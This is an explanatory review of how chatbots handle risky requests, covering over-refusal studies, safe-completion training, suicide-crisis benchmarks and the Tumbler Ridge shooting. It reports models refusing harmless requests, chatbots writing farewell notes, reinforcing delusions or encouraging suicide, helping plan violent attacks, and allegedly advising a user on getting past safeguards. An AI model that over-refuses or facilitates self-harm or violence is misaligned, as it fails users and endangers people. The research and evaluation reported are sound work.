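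The paper treats this gap between the scores and users' preferences as a fault in training. That is partly right, but a reward model also has to account for safety and honesty, and a deliberately vague answer may not be honest. Participants rated partial compliance about as transparent as a refusal with reasons, although the vague replies hid the fact that they left something out, and many participants probably didn't notice.

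People who don't know that an answer is incomplete may rely on it. A parent who asks which medicines to lock away could mistake a few general remarks for complete advice. People who later discover the omission may also trust the chatbot less, as can happen with disguised advertisements. A chatbot could avoid both problems by saying that it has left something out. The study did not test partial compliance in which the chatbot disclosed the omission, so people may have rated partial compliance well partly because the omission was hidden.

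### Judging the answer instead of the question

In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completion with its GPT-5 models. Earlier models had learned to decide from the question whether to answer fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a problem with the earlier approach, using two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks. An older model, o3, answered the neutrally worded request in full but refused the one that sounded more suspicious, although the information was equally dangerous in both cases.

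Safe completion judges the answer instead. In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without usable detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, it produces answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The helpfulness and safety scores both run from 0 to 1. A detailed but dangerous answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. Safe general guidance might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as it safely can. A refusal can also earn a good reward if the model explains it and suggests something useful.

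Under this method, OpenAI's policy on illicit behaviour still tells the model to refuse politely when someone states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. Disengaging in this way would be a poor response to someone who says they intend to harm themselves.

To isolate the effect of the safety training, OpenAI compared two models that differed only in that training. It also compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3, two models that differ in many other ways as well. Human reviewers judged answers to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour without knowing which model had produced each answer.

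| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining percentages for helpfulness are ties. Safe completion also made mistakes less serious, reducing the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third in the matched comparison. OpenAI's shorter public account, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, attributes this to models being more cautious about risky details even when they answer.

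This is good evidence that a model can become more helpful without becoming less safe, although OpenAI was testing its own method. The automated helpfulness scores rose partly because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark. The tests covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, so the results may not apply to requests about suicide.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft study, gives another reason to check answers as well as prompts. People rated how harmful 1,250 prompts were, and how harmful two OpenAI models' answers were. The answer was less harmful than the prompt in 61% of cases and more harmful in 3% (40 cases). In 32 of those 40 cases the prompt had looked entirely safe, so a filter that checked only prompts would have missed the harmful answer. Most of the harm in those 32 answers was mild.

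### Harmless requests that models refuse

A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests can also refuse harmless ones that sound similar. In *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), one model was asked how to blow up a balloon and replied that it could not help with anything that might cause harm.

Kim and Kim traced part of chatbots' tendency to refuse harmless requests to the stock apology at the start of many training examples. They divided each example into the apology ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons that followed, then trained models on different combinations. Llama-3.1-8B trained on both parts answered 39% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a set of prompts worded to look dangerous. Trained on the reasons alone, it answered 71%. The share of harmful requests it answered stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

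Putting "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons, instead of an apology, also reduced the share of harmless requests that the model answered, to 44%. Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening teaches a model to react to alarming words instead of to what the person wants. Reasons specific to the request worked better than general ones. The main tests used small models, so the effect may be weaker in the large ones that most people use.

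### Refusals informed by psychology

Another approach is to make the refusal itself supportive. *PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for refusing requests about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. Each reply should gently decline, suggest a step the person can take, point to outside help and close supportively. The suggestions draw on methods such as psychological first aid and safety planning.

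The researchers tested the instructions on Qwen 3.5 27B, an openly available model, with 500 prompts. The average quality score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100, and the share of replies that mentioned outside help rose from 65% to 95%.

A larger Qwen model gave these scores. The researchers chose it because it agreed best with two human raters, a doctoral student in psychology and a student of business informatics, on a sample of 50 replies. Agreement was moderate to substantial, with kappa values of 0.57 and 0.61 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Two of the four criteria were whether a reply used a psychological technique and whether it mentioned outside help. The model that wrote the replies had been instructed to do both, so part of the improvement shows only that it followed its instructions. Barmina and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence of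 users' safety.

A kind refusal does less damage than a curt one but still leaves the person without an answer, and the instructions also made the model refuse more often. On XSTest, it refused 78.5% of dangerous requests, up from 63.0%, but it also refused 24.0% of harmless ones, up from 12.4%. If one in 100 such requests were dangerous, the model would refuse about 74 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one.

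Training the model on supportive replies instead of giving it instructions sometimes made it treat factual questions as crises, or mistake victims and witnesses for people planning harm. It could then advise someone reporting violence to reflect on their own behaviour. *PSYCHOSAFE* attributes these errors to narrow training data, since the researchers had matched thousands of prompts to just 14 handwritten replies.

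### Satisfaction, safety and trust

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mix of correct answers, false answers and refusals. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones, but were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals. A company that trained its chatbot only to please users could therefore make it less safe.

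The chatbot refused these questions because it lacked information, not for safety reasons, but the study shows how repetition affects people's reactions. When participants saw two refusals in 18 replies, adding a reason raised their satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four refusals, the increase was small and not statistically significant. Refusing some questions did not make the chatbot's other answers seem more accurate, so there was no sign that its caution earned trust.

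*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on people in distress. They surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. Only 13 of the surveyed users had encountered a refusal while looking for support, so the study can show the range of reactions but not how common each one is.

Some users felt shame or anger when a chatbot refused or redirected them, and one compared a refusal to losing a friend. A man who mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he aged found it patronising to be told to see a doctor. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT urged him to seek help, but later decided that it had been right. His change of mind is a reason not to judge redirections only by people's immediate ratings.

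One experienced interviewee preferred blunt refusals because she could recognise them. She called gently worded refusals "camouflage" because they made it harder to tell when the chatbot had stopped engaging with her. Zheng and colleagues' participants saw each type of refusal only once, so their ratings could not capture this kind of suspicion, which builds up over time.

### What people do after a refusal

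None of these studies measures how many people rephrase a request, leave or turn to another model after a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the ways models refuse but does not test whether different styles affect trust, shame or attempts to negotiate. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes a dead end in which a chatbot repeats the same refusal and the user escalates or stops, but it does not show where people go next. The closest measure is people's stated willingness to keep using the chatbot in Zheng and colleagues' study, which may not match what they actually do.

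This gap matters because the safest response could depend on how many people turn to another model. Suppose 100 people make a dangerous request. After a flat refusal, 30 of them get a full answer from an unprotected model. After partial compliance, only 15 do, but all 100 also receive a partial answer that does 5% as much harm as a full one. The total harm is equivalent to 30 full answers after flat refusals and 20 after partial compliance (15 + 100 × 0.05). Flat refusals would be safer if each partial answer did more than 15% as much harm as a full one. Nobody has measured how many people leave after each type of response, so either could be safer.

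A company could partly learn how people react to refusals and redirections by randomly varying how its chatbot responds to borderline requests and tracking what people ask over the next few days. It would have to read a sample of the rephrased requests, because some people would be clarifying a harmless question and others would be trying to get around the refusal. To see who moved to another chatbot, researchers would need people who agreed to share their browsing records, as the toolbar users in Cheng and Yom-Tov's study of search engines did.

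## Chatbots and users at risk of suicide

Unlike a search engine, a chatbot can ask a person what has happened, draw on what they wrote weeks earlier and respond to distress that becomes obvious only over several messages. It can also express concern and give a helpline number in the same reply as the harmful content the person asked for. Because it answers sympathetically at any hour, some people tell it things they have told nobody else.

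OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that this estimate could change substantially as its methods improved. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applies the 0.15% share to 900 million weekly users to get 1.35 million people. By September 2026 ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which would put the number above 1.5 million if the share has not changed.

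### What the companies do

OpenAI combines blocking with redirection by training ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions on suicide or self-harm, offer a safer reply and show local crisis services. ChatGPT can then continue the conversation. In a sample reply that OpenAI published for a user with frightening delusions, ChatGPT gently disputes the delusion, suggests people to talk to, gives a crisis number and then asks what feels most frightening.

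Some safeguards operate outside the chatbot's reply. In September 2025 OpenAI began moving some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company said these models apply its safety guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT also adds mild friction to long sessions by suggesting breaks.

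OpenAI can also bring in another person. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when there are signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, which works in four steps:

- The user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept.
- If monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first.
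- Trained staff review the case, aiming to do so within an hour.
- If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up, without any of the chat.

Human review matters because the danger is rare. If the software detected 90% of the people in OpenAI's estimated 0.15% and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, then among a million users it would flag 1,350 correctly and nearly 10,000 wrongly. Only about one alert in eight would be right. OpenAI accepts that it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

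Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, called Trusted Contact a small step in the right direction. She told MPR News that a person can use an account without a contact, and that a friend who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no number. Warning the user is fair because it avoids a secret report to a friend, but it may also lead some people to stop writing about suicide.

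Other companies have given shorter accounts. Anthropic told Axios that it had invested in expert-informed training and in classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to recognise signs of crisis and show support in real time. Google said it was using its long-standing approach to crisis support in its AI tools. Both statements appear in Axios' *Study* (2026), and neither includes figures.

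### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 and reported three measures of how it handled conversations about suicide and self-harm:

| Evidence | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | Earlier GPT-5 | 65% fewer replies that fell short of OpenAI's policy |
| Clinicians' ratings of difficult conversations (n = 630) | GPT-4o | 52% fewer undesired replies |
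| Automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations | Earlier GPT-5 | 91% of replies followed the policy, up from 77% |

In the automated tests, failures fell from 23% to 9%, a 61% reduction, which is close to the estimate for real conversations. OpenAI chose the test cases because models tend to fail on them, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The company also reported reliability above 95% in difficult long conversations, where its safeguards had previously been weaker.

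These figures are good evidence that the model follows OpenAI's policy more often. They don't show whether users were safer, because OpenAI measured the model's replies and not what people did next. Clinicians also don't fully agree on what a good reply is. When they judged whether a response was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time, while two people guessing at random between two options would agree about half the time.

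### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

Independent tests have used other standards. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Most of them work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages. For each conversation they also settled a list of things a good reply should do, revising a draft that a language model had produced, and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is

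score = weight of the criteria it meets ÷ weight of all the criteria

If a conversation has three criteria with weights of 20, 10 and 10, a reply that misses only one of the 10-point criteria scores 75%. Three language models judged each criterion, and the majority decided. Their verdicts agreed with those of individual clinicians slightly more closely than the clinicians agreed with each other (kappa 0.73 against 0.64). A panel of entirely different models ranked the chatbots in almost the same order.

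The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, scored 41.2%, mostly because it often failed to register that the user was in crisis. The clinicians' own reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria when they wrote them. The averages hide large differences between the parts of a good reply:

| Part of the reply | Median model | Best model |
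|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Showing compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalating | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Including a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The low scores for disclaimers are weak evidence of poor care, since the software that drafted the criteria put a disclaimer in every list. De-escalation is a more serious weakness. Models were good at leaving out harmful material but much worse at helping a person become calmer or safer, which a test of refusals alone would not detect. Their scores barely rose as the danger became more urgent, averaging 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting.

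Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the specified resource steps 35.3% of the time. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest. A reply counted in these figures could still have given a general crisis line but left out a particular service or safety measure that the clinicians wanted.

Rein and colleagues checked 200 of these incomplete cases. The model mentioned some route to human help in 94.5% of them and named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. In 18% the final reply contained no route to help, usually because the model had mentioned one earlier and did not repeat it. In 5.5% it never offered one. If that rate holds across the 35.3%, the model never offered a route to help in about 2% of the conversations in which it had fully recognised the crisis.

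That 2% excludes conversations in which the model missed some sign of the crisis. Judging by the published counts, models met every recognition criterion in about 68% of the conversations, so roughly a third are excluded. Some of the omissions may be harmless. Clinicians agreed least about recognition, partly because they had no common rule on whether a reply must name the person's distress or can show understanding in other ways.

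The scores may also favour long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. The model that led on five of the seven parts wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may overcorrect, because a safety plan takes space, but someone in crisis may not read 747 words. Rein and colleagues also found only a weak link between the scores and clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

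Little of what the models left out was due to inability. Rein and colleagues had 22 of the models choose between their own reply and one that met a criterion they had missed. Of the weight they had lost, 85% was for criteria they could apply correctly when shown the wording, but without it they had not chosen the reply that met the criterion. In 39% of their explanations about missing resources, models explicitly defended the omission. Developers could therefore probably improve many of these replies through training or instructions, once they have decided whose standard to follow.

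One model's filter blocked replies in the wrong conversations. The model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations overall. The rate was 34.2% when the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% when the conversation was about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals as safe would score all of these blocked replies as safe.

### A helpline and a harmful answer in the same reply

Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, published a larger test in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions that eight developers released between May 2024 and July 2026. The users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real chats to make them more realistic. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

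The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed people to human support much more often than older ones did. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Progress has been uneven across companies. Chinese models were less likely to direct users to other people, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

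Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the person's situation as a practical task. Some models helped write farewell messages, or stories about suicide whose details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Axios reported that a reply could urge the person to seek support and still complete the task. Older models were more likely to produce the harmful material without offering help, so these mixed replies are an improvement, but they show that a reply can include a helpline number and still be unsafe.

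Blocking all creative writing about suicide would produce many false positives, because people write fiction, songs and memoirs about it for many reasons, including recovery. The useful evidence of risk is in the rest of the conversation, such as an earlier remark that the user has lost hope. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by the company mpathic that used 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. Models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases.

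Transluce also had access to the apps that most people use, whereas most evaluators test models through the developer API. It found the apps generally no safer than the API, apart from their banners with crisis resources. API results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a chatbot will write, but they can understate how often users see a helpline. Some replies that lacked a crisis resource in a test like DistressBench would have appeared with a banner in the app.

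Both studies mostly tested short conversations. Nearly all of the longer DistressBench conversations had three messages from the user, and Transluce's averaged about 20 messages in total. Rein and colleagues also collected 20 longer conversations, of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to make one small Gemini model fail. They succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to flatter or agree with the user in an unhealthy way. This isn't a normal failure rate, since the testers were trying to cause failures in a single model. Long conversations are still relevant because some people talk to a chatbot for months.

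### A death after a referral

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to act as her therapist and told it about her suicidal thoughts. Her parents, closest friend and human therapist did not know how serious those thoughts were. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, later gave reporters the nearly 1,800 pages of Rottenberg's conversations with ChatGPT, and MPR News published their account.

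ChatGPT recommended a therapist or doctor, a safety plan and the national crisis line, though nobody knows whether she contacted the line. Reiley thinks the advice was easy to ignore because it came as a long list. The chatbot at first refused to write a farewell message but later wrote one. The record therefore contains both a referral to help and a harmful task, as did many of Transluce's simulations.

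Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who was suicidal herself as a young adult, read the conversations. She said ChatGPT responded to Rottenberg's requests but not to her state of mind. Whiteside would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking when they came that day and what happened just before. She would also have explored why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist, and told her how many people in the same position had found someone they could trust.

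Suicide rarely has a single cause, and nobody can tell from one death what a different reply would have changed. ChatGPT has also changed since then. But a test that checked only whether the chatbot gave the crisis line's number would have passed a conversation in which the person remained alone with her thoughts.

### Whether to keep talking

Reiley believes her daughter would have confided more in other people without the chatbot. On this view, the chatbot draws disclosures away from people who could act on them. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that campaigns on children and technology, similarly argues that a chatbot's empathetic tone can feel helpful to teenagers while delaying real intervention. It also objects to chatbots that end their replies with follow-up questions to keep a conversation going.

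Wilcox wants someone with suicidal intent to reach a trained person who can assess the risk and arrange care. She has suggested that companies work with crisis services so that a human can join the chat. This would deal with the main weakness of a referral, which is that it leaves a distressed person to contact the service themselves. But if each of the 1.35 million people a week spent half an hour with a counsellor, the service would need about 19,000 counsellors, each spending 35 hours a week on these conversations, before counting false alarms. Limiting it to the most urgent tenth would reduce that to about 1,900.

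Stopping the conversation needs no such workforce, but some of Tang and colleagues' interviewees experienced it as rejection. Rein and colleagues cite research finding that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. In *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, Sentio, an American organisation that trains therapists, lists a break in the conversation among the faults of crisis replies, along with failing to acknowledge the risk or offer resources.

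Whiteside said that people with suicidal thoughts often feel isolated and ashamed, and that telling another person how they feel is an act of recovery. A quick referral may therefore not be enough. If a chatbot responds to a first disclosure with only a crisis line number, it could confirm the person's fear that they can't talk about suicide. By continuing the conversation, it could help them decide whom to tell and what to say.

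Both sides want the person to turn to other people, and Whiteside intends her questions to lead to that. A follow-up question can help someone understand what sets off their suicidal thoughts, or it can merely prolong the session. Counting questions or minutes of conversation would not distinguish these two effects. A better measure would be whether the person later contacted a friend, a clinician or a helpline.

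The value of ending a chat also depends on where the person goes next. IBTimes UK describes an April 2026 test in which researchers in New York and London gave five models a simulated user whose delusions grew over 116 turns. Claude and GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs, while Grok encouraged the user's suicide. The test used only one simulated user, so it cannot rank the companies reliably. But if a careful chatbot ends a conversation and the person moves to one that encourages suicide, h in the formula for harm averted could be far above 1.

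A company could compare these approaches in a randomized trial. It would show every user the crisis line, then give some a brief referral and others a longer conversation that encouraged them to contact a particular person. If 2% of the first group contacted a helpline or someone they knew, a trial with about 4,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3% in the second. ChatGPT has that many users at risk of suicide within hours. The trial would need clinical supervision and a way to learn what people did after the chat, perhaps through a follow-up message they had agreed to receive.

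### Laws that require a crisis protocol

California and New York now require some chatbots to have a crisis protocol. *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review published by the maker of a mental health app, discusses the two state laws alongside the published tests. Families have sued OpenAI, Google and other companies after suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, and Florida has sued OpenAI. Google and OpenAI deny the families' allegation that their chatbots encouraged self-harm, according to Jordan News.

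The effect of a required protocol depends on what regulators accept as one. If a helpline number is enough, most of the models in DistressBench already comply most of the time, but a reply that gives the number and then writes the farewell message would also comply. Regulators could instead run simulated conversations, much as researchers have audited Google's notices, and check whether the chatbot recognised the risk, withheld the harmful material and still offered a way to reach a person in its final reply. They would have to keep some of the conversations secret, as Rein and colleagues do with half of theirs, so that companies could not train their models to pass.

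## Chatbots and users who may be planning violence

When a user seems to be planning an attack, the people in danger don't know about the conversation, and the company that runs the chatbot may be the only one able to warn them. The company can refuse to answer, ban the user, offer support or call the police.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Six of the victims died at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police.

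### The ban

Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister why the company had banned the school shooter's ChatGPT account without referring it to the police. OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to make a referral. The company did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. According to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), checks for "furtherance of violent activities" had identified the account.

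About a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, an American law firm critical of OpenAI. British Columbia has since sued the company, alleging that the safety team recommended a referral and that chief executive Sam Altman was among those who overruled the team. The user was 17 when OpenAI decided against a referral. The company told The Globe and Mail that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

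In this case, OpenAI blocked the user without escalation and apparently without redirection, since O'Leary mentions no offer of help when OpenAI closed the account. The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed. O'Leary does not say when the user opened it.

In the formula for harm averted, h is about 1 for activity that moves to a second account on the same service, so the ban averted almost no harm from that activity. It may also have made the user harder to monitor, because reviewers of the new account would not have seen the old one's history.

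Later press reports allege that ChatGPT made matters worse. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported that the chatbot had vividly described classroom violence and advised the user on getting past its safeguards. The magazine did not describe its sources. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) covers a further allegation that ChatGPT gave advice about weapons and took part in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If those chats came after OpenAI banned her, the company had failed to stop the activity it banned her for.

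### What a report might have changed

Nobody can tell whether a report from OpenAI to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. The police had already answered several calls about the user's mental health, most recently that spring. They had also once seized guns from the home and later returned them to their lawful owner, about a month before the attack according to a relative. A report might have added little to what the police knew, or it might have persuaded them to keep the guns. Keeping the guns might still not have prevented the attack, because the police have said they never seized the main weapon. A court filing in November 2026 disputes this.

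The attacker may also have formed her plan after the June chats, so there may have been no plan in them to report. American prosecutors have charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that he and the attacker discussed preparations on the messaging service Discord from November 2025. The prosecutors also allege that the man knew what she intended and did not contact the police.

A single case that became known because of its outcome cannot show where the threshold for referral should be. Outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned without a referral, and how many of their owners later hurt someone.

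### OpenAI's new rules

O'Leary wrote two days after a meeting with four Canadian ministers. By then OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria so that it could refer a user who had not mentioned a target, means or time. She said the company would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. OpenAI also promised to give Canadian police a direct contact, as the ministers had asked, and to improve its detection of banned users who return.

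The claim about the June account is hard to test, because anyone who reviews the account today already knows what happened. OpenAI could mix the file with those of other banned users, remove identifying details and ask reviewers who don't know the outcomes which cases they would refer to the police. This would also show how many harmless people OpenAI would refer under the new criteria.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current process. Software flags a conversation, and trained staff read it along with the surrounding chat and any pattern of behaviour. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, where mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult decisions. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. A ban can cover a person's other accounts, and users can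 appeal. The published process doesn't include a formal warning before a ban.

British Columbia says in its lawsuit that Altman apologised but the promised reforms never came, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

### Other companies' thresholds

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 public documents from six American companies to find the conditions under which each company would report a private conversation to the authorities without being asked.

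| Company | Published grounds for disclosure | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Yes |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or customers | Not stated |
| Meta | Emergencies, but also fraud and the protection of rights and property | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to a person or to property | Not stated |
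| Google | Harm to rights, property or safety (police not named) | Not stated |
| xAI | Protection of rights, property or personal safety (police not named) | Not stated |

OpenAI's threshold looks the narrowest, but its privacy policy allows broader sharing with governments, and the company does not say which takes precedence. OpenAI is also the only one of the six companies to have said it does not refer self-harm cases to the police. None of the six requires an identifiable target for a report, lists the facts that would justify one or promises to tell the user afterwards.

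These findings cover published rules, and internal practice may be stricter or looser. The three people who rated the documents were all study authors, and they all agreed on 41 of 48 judgements.

### How chatbots respond to signs of violence

Company reviewers see a conversation only after the chatbot has begun to answer, so the chatbot's replies matter too. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots from accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The scenarios included school shootings and political assassinations, and the prompts contained clues such as racist remarks or incel terms.

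Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Only Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than not. Claude discouraged the user in 76% of responses and often added a crisis line, combining a block with redirection. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. The published scores also leave out false positives.

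Tech Against Terrorism, a group that monitors extremism online, ran a larger test of 27 models. It used more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and 32% of them produced usable information, according to DW. The group's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* reports that open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on the pilot results, warns that people can probably remove the controls from any model whose weights are public. For someone with the skill to use such a model, h could be far above 1 after a ban or refusal elsewhere.

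The benchmark used single questions, but danger may emerge only over a long conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real chats and found that when users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or facilitated violence in 17% of cases and validated the user's feelings in 59.6%. Validation is not necessarily a fault, since a chatbot can acknowledge anger while opposing violence. The study concerned people caught up in delusions, so 17% is not the rate for ordinary users.

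*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes a forthcoming benchmark for longer conversations about radicalisation. The benchmark simulates vulnerable users and checks the scores against the judgement of experts, some of whom work with people leaving extremist movements. Windeler and Rice promised results by the end of 2026.

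### Referral to human support

Windeler's organisation, Digital Public Square, is building the benchmark with the foundation behind the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism set up after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the initiative in 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023).

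The Christchurch Call has also discussed a referral tool with ThroughLine. ThroughLine is Google's partner for crisis notices, and OpenAI and Anthropic have hired it too. Its network has 1,600 helplines in 180 countries and covers self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that the new tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. In April 2026 the tool was in testing and had no release date, and ThroughLine had not decided whether the tool would ever alert the authorities.

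No published evaluation shows whether such a tool works. The nearest evidence comes from the search and social media campaigns that referred people to former extremists or counsellors, and few people asked for support in those campaigns. A chatbot might do better because it can explain the offer and respond to doubts. But Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Reuters that success may depend on the follow-up and on the services the tool sends people to.

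ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, argues against simply ending sensitive conversations, because the person may still have no support and nobody will know. Reuters also cites a New York University study, which found that stricter moderation had moved militant sympathisers to less regulated services such as Telegram. A company could refuse the dangerous request and still offer to put the user in touch with someone. This might suit some potential attackers, since a person planning violence may also be in distress. According to an FBI complaint, the Tumbler Ridge attacker had become increasingly suicidal as well as angry.

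### The costs of reporting more people

The main drawback of a lower threshold is false reports. Suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's billion users would carry out a serious attack in the coming year and that software flags 80 of them, along with 10,000 harmless people. The table compares two ways of reviewing these cases.

| Review | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Share of reports that are right |
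|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: refers 80% of flagged attackers and 5% of the others | 64 | 500 | 11% |
| Loose: refers 95% of flagged attackers and 20% of the others | 76 | 2,000 | 4% |

The looser rule catches 12 more attackers but also produces 1,500 more false reports, or 125 for each additional attacker. If the police stop half of the attackers reported to them, that means 250 more false reports for each additional attack prevented. Many people would accept that if a false report meant a short conversation with a trained officer, but fewer would if it often led to an arrest or an armed confrontation. The real numbers are unknown because companies have published little about how many people they report or how often those reports are wrong.

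A report to the police can have serious consequences even if no attack is under way. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. Cheon and colleagues cite a news report in which she said she had used Claude as a diary. They question whether words written only to an AI meet the legal definition of a threat, and they want a judge to review such a conversation before prosecutors use it to punish the user for its contents. The conversation could still serve as evidence of other crimes.

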